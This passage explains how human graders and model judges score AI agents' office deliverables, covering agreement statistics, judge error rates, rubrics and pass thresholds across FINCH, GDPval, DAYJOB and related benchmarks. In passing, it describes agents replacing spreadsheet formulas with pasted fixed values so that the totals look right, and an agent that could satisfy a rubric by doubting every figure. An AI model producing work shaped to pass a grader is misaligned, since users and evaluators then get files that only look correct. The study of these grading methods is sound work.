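|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 30 passes and 50 fails, so their raw agreement is 80%. But they would sometimes agree even if they handed out grades without opening the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

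kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what chance would produce if each grader kept the same pass rate. Both would pass a deliverable 0.45 × 0.35 = 15.75% of the time, and both would fail it 0.55 × 0.65 = 35.75% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 51.5%, and kappa is:

(0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.59

The graders' kappa was 0.59, meaning that they achieved 59% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the graders agreed less often than chance would predict.

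Cohen's kappa compares two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even if some of them skipped some items, and it starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example, the observed disagreement is 20%. The expected disagreement is calculated by pooling all 200 grades, of which 80 are passes and 120 are fails. Two grades drawn at random from this pool would differ 48.2% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.482, or 0.59. Alpha and kappa are often this close when there are two graders and two possible grades.

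Alpha is more useful for ratings on a scale, because it can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could automate various tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need. At least two experts rated each task, with additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of its ratings at 1 or less. Alpha was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement. Alpha can still be low when the ratings for each task are close together, because if nearly every task gets a 3 or a 4, a one-point disagreement between experts is as large as the differences between tasks.

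### Unbalanced labels

Raw agreement can be especially misleading when nearly all the grades are the same. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, describe a benchmark from Apple in which an AI model plays the user and sends the agent requests and images. Another model, the user judge, checks whether this simulated user behaved plausibly. To test the judge, one person labeled 100 of the same sessions:

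| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Person fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The raw agreement between the person and the judge is 77%, but kappa is only 0.142. The person passed 90% of the sessions and the judge passed 79%, so chance alone would produce 73.2% agreement (0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21). The judge failed four of the ten sessions that the person failed, and it also failed 17 that the person passed. A judge that passed every session would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, and a kappa of zero.

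The same benchmark also has a more balanced set of labels. Three experts independently decided whether the agent completed its task in each of the 100 sessions, without seeing a model judge's verdict. By majority vote, they passed 44% of the sessions. Pairs of experts agreed 89.3% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.782. Raw agreement is only about 12 percentage points higher than for the user judge, but kappa is more than five times as high.

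Ma and colleagues attribute the user judge's low kappa to the difficulty of detecting rare failures. With so few failures, kappa is also sensitive to a handful of cases. If the judge had caught seven of the ten failures instead of four, with everything else unchanged, kappa would have been 0.32. Publishing the whole table is therefore better than publishing any single coefficient, because readers can see how often the two agree on passes and on failures.

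FINCH's labels are much better balanced. If two people had each passed 38.4% of GPT-5.1 Pro's deliverables, the published pass rate, they would agree on about 53% of them by chance. A kappa for FINCH's human grades would therefore be quite informative if there were a second set of grades.

### Pass/fail grading in the Remote Labor Index

Three evaluators judge each deliverable in the Remote Labor Index, and the majority decides whether it passes. Mazeika and colleagues chose a reasonable-client standard to limit the effect of personal taste. The evaluators were asked to spend at most 20 minutes on each deliverable and spent 11.4 minutes on average. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

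The 94.4% agreement figure is hard to interpret because almost everything failed. Even the best agent at launch passed just 2.5% of the projects. Assuming the figure refers to pairs of evaluators, kappa would be 0.69 if each evaluator passed 10% of the deliverables, but 0.27 if each passed 4%. The 4% rate is closer to the agents' published scores. The evaluators may have been very good at recognizing work that no client would accept, but there were too few acceptable deliverables to show how well they agreed on those.

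Newer agents are a harder test of the evaluators because their higher pass rates make chance agreement less likely. Evaluators would agree by chance about 52% of the time at Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3%, compared with 95% at a pass rate of 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations to counter this.

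The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, taking 17.4 minutes on average, and could prefer either one or call a tie. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases.

### Blind comparison in GDPval

In GDPval, graders from the relevant occupation compare an AI deliverable with one from a human professional. They see the request and the reference files, then rank the unlabeled deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three people grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model could take about one person's working year.

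The comparison was not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the contents unchanged, and some models had recognizable habits. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, for example, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognized an AI deliverable might have judged it more harshly or generously.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂:

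agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

GDPval scores agreement between pairs of evaluators by counting identical verdicts as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a preference as 0.5. The average was 70.8%. The Remote Labor Index's lower figure of 56.9% for comparisons counts only identical verdicts. If the Index's percentages also refer to pairs of evaluators, 37.2% of the pairs combined a tie with a preference, and counting these as half raises its agreement to 75.5%, slightly above GDPval's.

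Chance agreement is also higher on GDPval's scale. Graders who chose at random among the three answers would score 56%, and graders who never called a tie and split their preferences evenly would score 50%. Correcting the 70.8% for chance in the same way as kappa gives 0.34 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. These values are rough because they depend on how often graders gave each answer. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because GDPval's scores are ordered, but alpha and a weighted form of kappa can both handle ordered scores.

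### Why the two kinds of verdict are not comparable

| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Graders per deliverable | Average time | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINCH | Pass or fail | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Remote Labor Index, main score | Would a reasonable client accept it? | 3 | 11.4 minutes | 94.4%, identical verdicts |
| Remote Labor Index, comparison | Which of two AI deliverables is better, or a tie | 3 | 17.4 minutes | 56.9%, identical verdicts |
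| GDPval | Is the AI's or the professional's deliverable better, or a tie | 3 | Over an hour | 70.8%, with half credit for near misses |

Annotators can grade a deliverable pass/fail against a minimum standard or compare it with another deliverable. If an agent produced 100 usable reports and an expert produced 100 slightly better ones, the agent would pass every time but lose every comparison. An unusable report could also win a comparison if the other report were even worse.

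GDPval gives evidence of how large this difference can be. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human professional's work and asked other experts to rate them. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts judged the model's work better than the human's. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was acceptable but weaker. A grader who asked only whether the work was usable might therefore have passed about 70% of these deliverables.

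Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in GDPval in October 2025, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, far above the best pass rate in the Remote Labor Index at the time. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks use different projects and different types of verdict.

The agreement figures aren't comparable either. Graders usually find it easy to agree that a corrupted file should fail, but hard to choose between two good reports. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, graders may disagree more even if they are just as careful.

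### When disagreement is an error

Graders may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a hidden sheet or misreading the instruction. Showing each grader the other's reasons is a simple way to check. If a grader changes the verdict after seeing that a total is wrong, the first verdict was an error.

If two graders have seen the same evidence and still disagree, they may be applying different but reasonable standards, as in the two treatments of the van. They may also differ about how serious a fault is. An accountant who will reuse a workbook every month has good reason to fail it for containing typed numbers, while a manager who needs one figure for a meeting may not care. GDPval's graders often considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness, so some of their disagreement was probably about taste.

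The pattern of disagreements can help separate these causes. In the first table above, grader A passed 15 deliverables that grader B failed, but B passed only five that A failed. If both had made random mistakes at the same rate, the numbers would probably be closer. A may have a more lenient standard, which the two could check by discussing those 15 deliverables.

Benchmark makers can settle some of these questions in advance by writing down what a deliverable must contain. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 130 healthcare and finance tasks from Surge AI, with three layers of review for correctness, completeness and solvability. In one task, somebody has entered a share price given in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The agent must recommend holding back a client's reports until somebody corrects the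 value. It doesn't get credit for recommending a hold only until somebody confirms which unit the source used.

Fund accountants could reasonably disagree about whether an otherwise correct memo should fail because of that wording. A written rule makes graders more likely to give the same verdict, but their agreement then shows only that they can apply the rule. To find out whether the rule is sound, the benchmark's makers would have to ask other professionals about it before grading starts.

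Detailed rules can also magnify small errors. A DAYJOB attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and the median number of criteria is 47.5 in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. A model judge does the grading, but suppose two people graded a flawless deliverable against 50 criteria, each with a 1% chance of wrongly marking any given criterion as unmet. If all their errors were independent, each person would pass the deliverable only 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and the two would agree on the final verdict just 52% of the time.

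### Better grading procedures

The most direct remedy is for two people to grade the same deliverables independently. They only need to do this for a random sample. If they double-grade only the difficult cases, they will underestimate their overall agreement.

For FINCH, grading all 344 deliverables a second time looks feasible. At 20 minutes each, the maximum that the Remote Labor Index suggests for a pass/fail verdict, it would take about 115 hours, compared with more than 700 hours for the annotation. Large workbooks might take longer, especially if graders also checked for formulas that an agent had replaced with fixed values.

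A third grader can then settle the disagreements by casting a deciding vote or by reading both sets of reasons. A majority vote works well against random slips. If three graders each independently misjudged 10% of deliverables, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. Voting doesn't help when all three overlook the same thing, and a two-to-one result can hide a legitimate difference of opinion. An adjudicator who reads the reasons can record whether the disagreement came from a grader's mistake, an ambiguous instruction or different standards.

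If the instruction was ambiguous, the benchmark's makers can rewrite it or accept both answers. If they rewrite it, they have to rerun every agent on the task, because the earlier attempts followed a different instruction. Accepting both answers only requires regrading the deliverables that failed.

It also helps if the graders didn't write the task. A task writer who had $3,000 in mind may not notice that the instruction also allows $6,000, and may fail a good answer that uses the second figure. GDPval brought in additional professionals to grade deliverables. FINCH's papers use "annotators" for both the people who wrote the workflows and the people who graded the results, and don't say whether anyone graded results for a workflow they had written.

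Finally, benchmark makers can publish each grader's verdicts alongside the final ones. In the first table above, the agent would score 45% from grader A and 35% from grader B. Both graders passed the same 30% of the deliverables, and another 20% passed with only one grader. If readers saw only an agreed score of, say, 40%, they wouldn't know that a second agent that scored 44% might be ahead only because of differences in grading.

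## How model judges grade open-ended deliverables

Experts take so long to grade office work that many benchmarks instead use a program or a model judge, which is an AI model that grades deliverables. A program is cheaper and applies its rule the same way every time, but somebody has to find a rule that separates good work from bad. For a workbook, the obvious rule is that every cell should match the reference output.

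### What a program can check

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of 321 business spreadsheet tasks, mostly grades this way. For most tasks, its makers took a complete workbook and removed parts of it or added errors. A program compares the agent's starting file with the complete workbook to find the cells the agent has to change. It then scores the agent on the share of those cells that have the right value, and on the share of tasks in which every cell matches, including those the agent should have left alone.

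Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, got 89.7% of the target cells right on average in the financial modeling tasks, but only 34% of its workbooks matched completely. These tasks average about 1,165 target cells, so a workbook can fail even if very few are wrong. The program doesn't distinguish between a wrong profit forecast and a harmless extra label.

This kind of comparison is fair only when a task has a single correct workbook. SpreadsheetBench 2 therefore required every task to have a unique solution. It had two experts who hadn't worked on the task solve it from the instruction and starting file, and revised the task if the solutions differed.

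Many of FINCH's workflows couldn't meet that requirement. If an agent inserts a column for notes, every cell to the right of it moves and no longer matches. Formulas can also differ while giving the same result, since one agent may add two cells with a plus sign and another with the SUM function. Comparing values instead of formulas solves this second problem, but then an agent can pass by typing the right number where a formula should be.

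Written answers are even harder to grade, because two good summaries may have almost no sentences in common, while a bad one can closely resemble the reference. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents, gives the example of an answer that names nearly the same companies as the reference but includes one that a footnote rules out. A program that measures overlapping words would give that answer a high score.

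Programs are still useful for narrower checks, such as whether a file opens or contains error values. They can also check results in a workbook with an unfamiliar layout if the agent reports those results separately. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 101 tasks in which agents build financial models from scratch. The agent chooses the layout but must also answer questions about the results, 130 of them in one task. A program checks these answers and 19 other criteria. A model judge grades the remaining 109 criteria, such as whether the row labels are clear.

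### What FINCH's judge receives

FINCH's judge is GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that can read both text and images. Three full copies of a large workbook (the input, the reference output and the agent's version) would be expensive to process and might not fit into the model's memory. When the agent has edited an existing workbook, the software that Dong and colleagues built therefore gives the judge the instruction and four kinds of evidence:

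- A diff from the input to the reference output, which lists the changes in the accepted answer.
- A diff from the input to the agent's file, which lists the changes the agent made.
- A reduced view of each sheet with changes. It has the first ten rows, the last ten rows and the first five columns, plus every row and column that contains an edited cell.
- Screenshots of the changed sheets from all three files.

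Suppose that a sheet has 5,000 rows and 60 columns, and that somebody edited one cell in the middle. The reduced view keeps 21 full rows and six full columns:

21 × 60 + (5,000 − 21) × 6 = 31,134 cells

That is about a tenth of the sheet's 300,000 cells. The judge still gets the headings, which are usually at the top and on the left, and everything in the same row or column as the edit. Much less is cut from a narrow sheet, where the first five columns may be most of the data. The screenshots show charts, merged cells and colors that depend on a cell's value, which are hard to describe in text.

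A newly created workbook has no earlier version to compare it with, and any part of it could be wrong. The software therefore extracts all the values and formulas from both the reference output and the agent's file, and takes a screenshot of every sheet. For a written answer, the judge gets the reference answer, the agent's response and any input files needed to check them. Dong and colleagues note that the choice between these methods depends on the form of the deliverable. A calculation task, for example, may end in an edited workbook, a new one or a sentence.

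### Four criteria and one verdict

The judge considers four criteria:

- **Completeness:** whether the agent did everything the instruction asked.
- **Correctness:** whether the values and formulas are right.
- **Avoidance of unrequested edits:** whether the agent left everything else alone.
- **Readability:** whether the format and structure are clear.

The model judge then gives a single pass or fail grade with a short explanation. Like FINCH's human graders, it can accept good work that differs from the reference output. In web search tasks, it also allows figures to differ by up to 1%, because online sources don't always agree.

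Dong and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the four criteria. The judge has to decide whether the agent fulfilled the instruction satisfactorily overall, and the criteria can conflict. For example, an agent that tidies up inconsistent date formats makes the sheet more readable but also makes an edit that nobody requested.

The judge can also score each criterion separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the correctness criterion in 36.0% of workflows, completeness in 55.8%, avoidance of unrequested edits in 55.8% and readability in 65.1%. The same judge gave it an overall pass rate of 29.1%. If these figures come from the same round of grading, the judge accepted the values and formulas but still failed the work in at least 12 workflows. The four scores are not fully independent, because the judge assigns them all in one response and may confuse one criterion with another.

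### A correct total without its formula

Suppose that a sheet lists 120 invoices in rows 2 to 121, with the amounts in column F and their total in cell F122. The instruction is to correct a cleaning invoice from $1,540 to $1,450. The agent does so, but it also types the new total over the formula:

| | Input | Reference output | Agent's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning invoice (F47) | 1,540 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
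| Total shown on screen (F122) | 86,310 | 86,220 | 86,220 |
| Contents of F122 | =SUM(F2:F121) | =SUM(F2:F121) | 86220 |

If an agent replaces a formula with its correct result, a person comparing the agent's file with the reference output on screen sees the same total in both. The grader would have to click on the cell to notice the missing formula, and FINCH's human graders sometimes overlooked such changes. A screenshot also shows only the number. The lost formula appears as a change in the diff between the input file and the agent's file, but not in the diff between the input file and the reference output.

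A diff can miss problems too. If the agent had also dragged a chart over the last few invoices, a list of changed cells wouldn't include that, but a person or model judge could see it in the screenshot.

*MBABench* (2026), the predecessor of MBABench-2.0, found a much larger case of the same fault. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the model judge caught that Claude had calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in. The numbers were correct, but they wouldn't update if somebody changed an assumption.

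Replacing a formula with a fixed value does no harm in a final record that nobody will change, and Dong and colleagues found that their judge was sometimes too strict about such replacements.

### An error outside the reduced view

Any cell the agent changes should appear in the diff, as long as the software can read the file. The judge is more likely to miss a problem in an unchanged cell.

Suppose the instruction also asks for a total that leaves out cancelled invoices, and column H gives each invoice's status. The agent and the expert who wrote the reference output both use a formula that skips rows marked "Cancelled". But the status in row 80, a $600 invoice, is spelled "Canceled", so both totals include that invoice and are $600 too high.

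The reduced view contains all of columns A to F, because it always includes the first five and F has edited cells. It shows column H only in the first and last ten rows and in row 47, which has the cleaning invoice, so it omits the status in row 80. That status isn't in either diff, and the two formulas agree, so the judge will probably pass the work. The screenshot may include the cell, but the judge would have to notice one missing letter in an image of 122 rows.

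An agent that spotted the odd spelling might score lower. If it left the $600 out of the total, its answer would differ from the reference output and the reduced view wouldn't show why, so the judge might fail the better answer. The agent could prevent this by explaining the difference or by correcting the spelling, which would bring row 80 into the diff and the reduced view.

### Rubrics written for each task

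FINCH uses the same four criteria for every workflow, whereas a rubric written for this task could include "The total leaves out the $600 invoice in row 80." Somebody would have to find the problem first, but every judge would then be prompted to check for it.

More precise criteria leave the judge less to work out. Tang and colleagues, for example, made vague criteria more specific for Workspace-Bench. A judge given "Is the calculation correct?" has to do the calculation itself or guess from how convincing the work looks, while a judge given "Does the final value equal $81,300?" only has to find the value and compare it.

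The specific criterion works only if $81,300 is the only acceptable answer. If the request didn't say whether to include sales tax, the criterion would fail a reasonable answer that the vague one might have passed. Expert reviewers can prevent this by adding a tolerance or a second acceptable value.

DAYJOB's rubrics contain such tolerances. In the task about a share price in South African cents, the memo must state that the holding is overstated by about $25.7 million, and the judge accepts anything from $25.5 million to $25.9 million. Some of the rubric's 20 criteria are prohibitions, such as one against calling another company's correct share price wrong. Without prohibitions, an agent could find the real error by casting doubt on every price in the file. Finley and colleagues count 16% of the criteria in the healthcare tasks and 8% in the public finance tasks as prohibitions.

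DAYJOB's rubrics also require things that nobody asked for. In one task, a clinician wants a reading of some lab results before sending home a patient with apparent Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the face. The patient's chart also mentions neck pain and slightly slurred speech. The rubric requires the agent to question the diagnosis and recommend urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes, because the patient may have a torn artery. This requirement is reasonable because the evidence is in the files, and a colleague who saw it and said nothing would be doing the job badly. Penalizing an agent for leaving out something nobody requested is harder to justify when the missing item is an optional extra, such as an additional chart.

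Writing a separate rubric for every task takes a lot of expert time. MBABench-2.0 instead uses a shared list of 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every task and 36 only where relevant. One of the 36 requires a single date cell that controls the whole timeline, so an analyst can postpone a transaction by changing that cell. Companies have different conventions for things like negative numbers, so every agent gets a guide to the expected style, but not the rubric. A shared list also makes the judge easier to test, since each criterion comes up in many tasks. The list can't cover details specific to one task, such as a particular $600 invoice, but a question with a known answer can catch mistakes in them.

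Benchmark makers can also test a rubric before using it. For GDP.pdf, Garre and colleagues check that the reference answer passes its own rubric and that a deliberately bad answer fails the task's central criterion.

### Judges that open files and run code

GDP.pdf gives its judge only the agent's answer and one criterion at a time. It leaves out the source document and the reference answer, so that the reference can't influence the judge's decision. This is possible because the answers are text and each criterion includes the facts needed to check it. A judge grading a workbook needs access to the file itself.

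DAYJOB's judge is an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.8. After the tested agent finishes, the judge enters the same isolated computing environment with the request, the names of the input files and the full rubric. It can open any file, run code and read the log of the tested agent's actions. Its instructions are to recalculate values instead of trusting a formula, check how finished documents look on the page, and cite the file and content behind each verdict. The tested agent's description of a file doesn't count as evidence, so if it writes that all the formulas are intact, the judge has to check the workbook. The judge's time limit is a minute and a half per rubric criterion, with a minimum of 40 minutes, which gives it nearly an hour and a half for a typical finance task.

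*DUET* (2026) describes a method for improving an agent and its grader together, which produced similar instructions. One of the resulting grader prompts, for spreadsheet tasks, tells the grader to start with a cell-by-cell diff between the input and the output. The grader should read both the formulas and their results, calculate the expected answer itself where it can, and avoid guessing from formulas what a sheet looks like. A grader following these instructions would catch the missing invoice formula and a chart that covers the data.

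A judge of this kind could find the misspelled status in row 80, but it might not look there. FINCH's method gives the judge a complete list of edits every time. The two approaches could work well together if the judge started from FINCH's diffs and then opened the files to check anything the diffs don't explain. Dong and colleagues suggest using agents as judges as a promising next step for FINCH.

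### Strict pass and partial credit

After deciding which criteria a deliverable meets, the judge's verdicts still have to become a score. A strict pass requires every criterion. Partial credit is the share of criteria met. Some benchmarks use a rule in between, such as DAYJOB: Tax, a set of 50 tax tasks from October 2026, which requires 95% of the criteria. A deliverable that meets nine out of ten gets these results:

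| Rule | Where it appears | Result for 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | DAYJOB's main score, GDP.pdf's ranking | Fail |
| At least 95% | DAYJOB: Tax | Fail |
| At least 90% | DAYJOB, as an extra score | Pass |
| All but one | DAYJOB, as an extra score | Pass |
| At least 80% | Workspace-Bench | Pass |
| Partial credit | GDP.pdf and Workspace-Bench | 0.90 |

The choice of passing rule has a large effect on the scores. On DAYJOB's leaderboard of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 23.9% of its finance attempts under the strict rule, 32.9% when it could miss one criterion, and 58.3% when it needed only 90%. The ranking changed much less. Claude Opus 5.5 came first under every rule, and the order of the models at 95% was close to the strict order. Readers can therefore use any of these scores to compare models, but they need to check the rule to know how often the work is finished.

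Average partial credit can hide differences that matter to a user. Suppose agent A meets nine of ten criteria on each of ten tasks, while agent B meets all ten on nine tasks and none on the last. Both average 90%, but A has no strict passes and B has nine. A's work may still be more useful than B's if its only fault each time is a missing title, but if the fault is a wrong total, every file A produced needs repair.

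Partial credit also depends on how the rubric's author divides up the work. If eight criteria concern the format and two concern the calculation, an agent with a useless calculation can still score 80%. The averaging method affects the overall score too. Suppose an agent meets all six criteria on one task and 12 of 30 on another. GDP.pdf's method averages the two tasks' scores, 100% and 40%, to get 70%. Workspace-Bench's method divides the total criteria met by the total number of criteria, which gives 18 out of 36, or 50%.

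### When one missed criterion should fail the work

In DAYJOB's share-price task, a memo that recommends holding the reports only until someone confirms the currency unit can meet 19 of the 20 criteria, enough to pass at a 95% threshold. But confirming the unit doesn't correct the reports, so a manager who followed the advice literally could send them out with the error uncorrected. Finley and colleagues use this case to show that a lower threshold is dangerous when every criterion counts equally.

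DAYJOB: Tax nevertheless uses a 95% threshold. In one of its tasks, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to close its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date lets her exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. But if the sale slips past August 2027, she could lose that exclusion, because she will no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. In its announcement of the benchmark, Surge AI (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time. If the deadline were one criterion among 20 or more, an agent could leave it out and still pass.

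A strict rule would prevent this, but good advice could then fail because of a trivial omission or a single grading mistake on a long rubric.

One alternative is to give important criteria more weight. Harbor's *Judge Criteria*, the documentation for the grading software that DAYJOB uses, describes this option, although DAYJOB weights all criteria equally. If the missed criterion in the earlier example had a weight of five and the other nine a weight of one each, the score would fall from 90% to 64% (9/14). Even with weighting, a response can still offset a serious failure by passing enough minor criteria.

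Poeltl and colleagues avoid that problem by making some requirements compulsory. An MBABench-2.0 workbook passes only if all its answers are correct and it violates no more than a set number of the other criteria at each of four levels of importance. This tolerance allows for mistakes by the judge as well as the agent.

Somebody has to decide which criteria are compulsory, preferably before seeing any agent's work. A sensible rule is to make a criterion compulsory if the person receiving the file wouldn't notice the fault or couldn't fix it before it did harm. Most people would notice a missing title, but they probably wouldn't notice an invoice total typed in as a number instead of calculated with a formula, because it looks right until somebody changes an invoice.

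## How far a model judge can be trusted

To test a model judge, benchmark makers usually have people grade the same deliverables and treat the human grades as correct. The judge's mistakes are then either false passes, where it passes a deliverable that people failed, or false failures, where it fails one that people passed.

A model judge's wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in the overall pass rate. If a judge passes ten deliverables that people failed and fails ten that people passed, its pass rate is the same as theirs, even though it graded 20 deliverables differently. These errors may not matter to someone who only wants the agent's overall score, but they matter a great deal to a company that uses the judge to decide which files to send out.

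### Rebuilding FINCH's comparison

Dong and colleagues compared their GPT-5-mini judge with people on all 344 deliverables that people had graded. They published totals and percentages instead of full tables, but the table for Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows from their figures. People passed 43 of its 172 deliverables, and the judge also passed 88.4% of those, which is 38. The judge passed 50 in all, and people accepted 76.0% of them, which is also 38. The other cells follow by subtraction:

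| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People passed | People failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Judge failed | 5 | 117 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 129 | 172 |

The judge and the people agreed on 155 deliverables (90.1%), close to the 90.2% that Dong and colleagues report. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.75.

The judge was more reliable when it failed a deliverable than when it passed one. People had accepted only five of the 122 deliverables it failed, but had rejected 12 of the 50 it passed, nearly a quarter. This is partly because most of the agent's work was bad, so the judge had far more chances to pass bad work than to fail good work. A team short of time could have people recheck only the 50 passes. That would catch every false pass but miss the five good deliverables the judge failed.

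The figures for GPT-5.1 Pro don't fit together. People passed 66 of its deliverables and the judge passed 72. The reported recall, the share of human passes that the judge also passed, implies 55 shared passes. The reported precision, the share of the judge's passes that people accepted, implies 53:

| GPT-5.1 Pro | Reported | If 55 shared passes | If 53 shared passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.3% |
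| Precision | 73.6% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Agreement | 82.1% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| False passes | | 17 | 19 |
| False failures | | 11 | 13 |
| Shared failures | | 89 | 87 |
| Kappa | | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The reported agreement of 82.1% matches neither version, nor any whole number of deliverables out of 172, since 141 would be 82.0% and 142 would be 82.6%. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different set of grades. The version published in July 2026 repeats the agreement and recall but leaves out the precision.

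The inconsistency is small enough that the main result still holds. The judge was less reliable on GPT-5.1 Pro's work than on Claude's. It passed only six more deliverables than people did but disagreed with them on at least 28, so comparing pass rates greatly understates the disagreement.

### Changing the judge

Dong and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, a stronger model, as the judge:

| Agent | GPT-5-mini as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | People |
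|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Pro | 41.9% | 37.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.1% | 23.2% | 25.0% |

Changing the judge lowered the two agents' pass rates by 4.7 and 5.9 percentage points, even though their work was the same. Scores from different judges therefore don't belong in the same ranking. The gap between the agents was steadier, at 12.8 points when GPT-5-mini judged, 14.0 when GPT-5.1 did and 13.4 when people did.

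GPT-5.1 came closer to the human pass rates, but Dong and colleagues don't report how often it agreed with people on individual deliverables. It passed about 64 of GPT-5.1 Pro's deliverables, and people passed 66. With those totals, GPT-5.1 and people could have disagreed on as few as two deliverables or as many as 130. GPT-5.1 is probably the better judge, but the pass rates alone can't establish that.

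A model judge can mislabel individual cases and still produce an overall rate close to the human one, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products, checked a model judge against human labels and found eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These 24 errors shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

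### When the judge is right and people are wrong

All these figures are calculated as if the human grades were correct, but Dong and colleagues found cases in which the judge was right and the human graders were wrong, such as when the graders missed that an agent had replaced formulas with fixed values.

In the tables above, such a case counts as a false failure by the judge, as does one in which the judge was too strict about a harmless replacement. A third cause of false failures is that the software that prepares the files can't read some unusual or damaged workbooks that a person can still open. The judge then fails good work because it never received a usable copy.

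Dong and colleagues don't say how many cases had each cause, and the numbers are small enough for this to matter. If people were wrong about three of Claude's five false failures, the agent would have 40 good deliverables instead of 43, and the judge would have recognized 95% of them instead of 88%.

A second person could settle most of this by reading the judge's explanation and inspecting the file wherever the judge and the first person disagreed. They disagreed on between 45 and 49 deliverables in FINCH, which would take about 16 hours to review at 20 minutes each. The second person should also check a sample of the agreements, because the judge and the first person may have missed the same error.

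### Correcting a pass rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a formula can estimate the pass rate that people would have given. It needs two rates:

- The **false pass rate** is the share of bad deliverables that the judge passes.
- The **false failure rate** is the share of good deliverables that the judge fails.

The judge's passes consist of the good deliverables it recognizes and the bad ones it lets through:

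judge's pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false failure rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false pass rate

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false failure rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges and add a way to calculate the uncertainty.

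FINCH offers a good case for trying it. The GPT-5-mini judge passed 43.0% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.5, or 74 of 172. The model had only just come out, so Dong and colleagues didn't have people grade its work. The judge's error rates therefore have to come from one of the other two agents:

| | Errors measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Errors measured on GPT-5.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| False pass rate | 12/129 = 9.3% | 17/106 = 16.0% |
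| False failure rate | 5/43 = 11.6% | 11/66 = 16.7% |
| Corrected pass rate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.6% | 40.1% |
| Approximate 95% range | 32% to 56% | 26% to 54% |

The published figures are inconsistent about the number of shared passes for GPT-5.1 Pro. The second column uses 55. Using 53 instead hardly changes the corrected rate, which becomes 40.2%.

Either column is defensible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.5 and may make similar mistakes. But GPT-5.1 Pro is closer to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability, so both may be more likely to get one cell wrong in an otherwise good workbook than to produce an obviously broken file. The human grades may also contain errors. If people misgraded three of Claude Sonnet 4.5's deliverables, as supposed above, the first column's estimate falls from 42.6% to 39.5%.

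The ranges are wide because an agent's score would vary with a different selection of 172 workflows, and because the judge's error rates are estimated from a few dozen cases. Both ranges include 38.4%, the pass rate human evaluators gave GPT-5.1 Pro, so it's unclear which of the two agents was better. The ranges also extend above 50%. Dong and colleagues write that both agents solved fewer than half the workflows under human evaluation, but Claude Opus 4.5 had no human evaluation.

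### Why the error changes with the agent's ability

Subtracting about four points from every automated score would not correct the scores, even though GPT-5-mini overstated both agents by roughly that much, because the error in the formula depends on how good the agent is. Most of a weak agent's deliverables are bad, so the judge has many chances to pass bad work and few to fail good work. The reverse is true for a strong agent.

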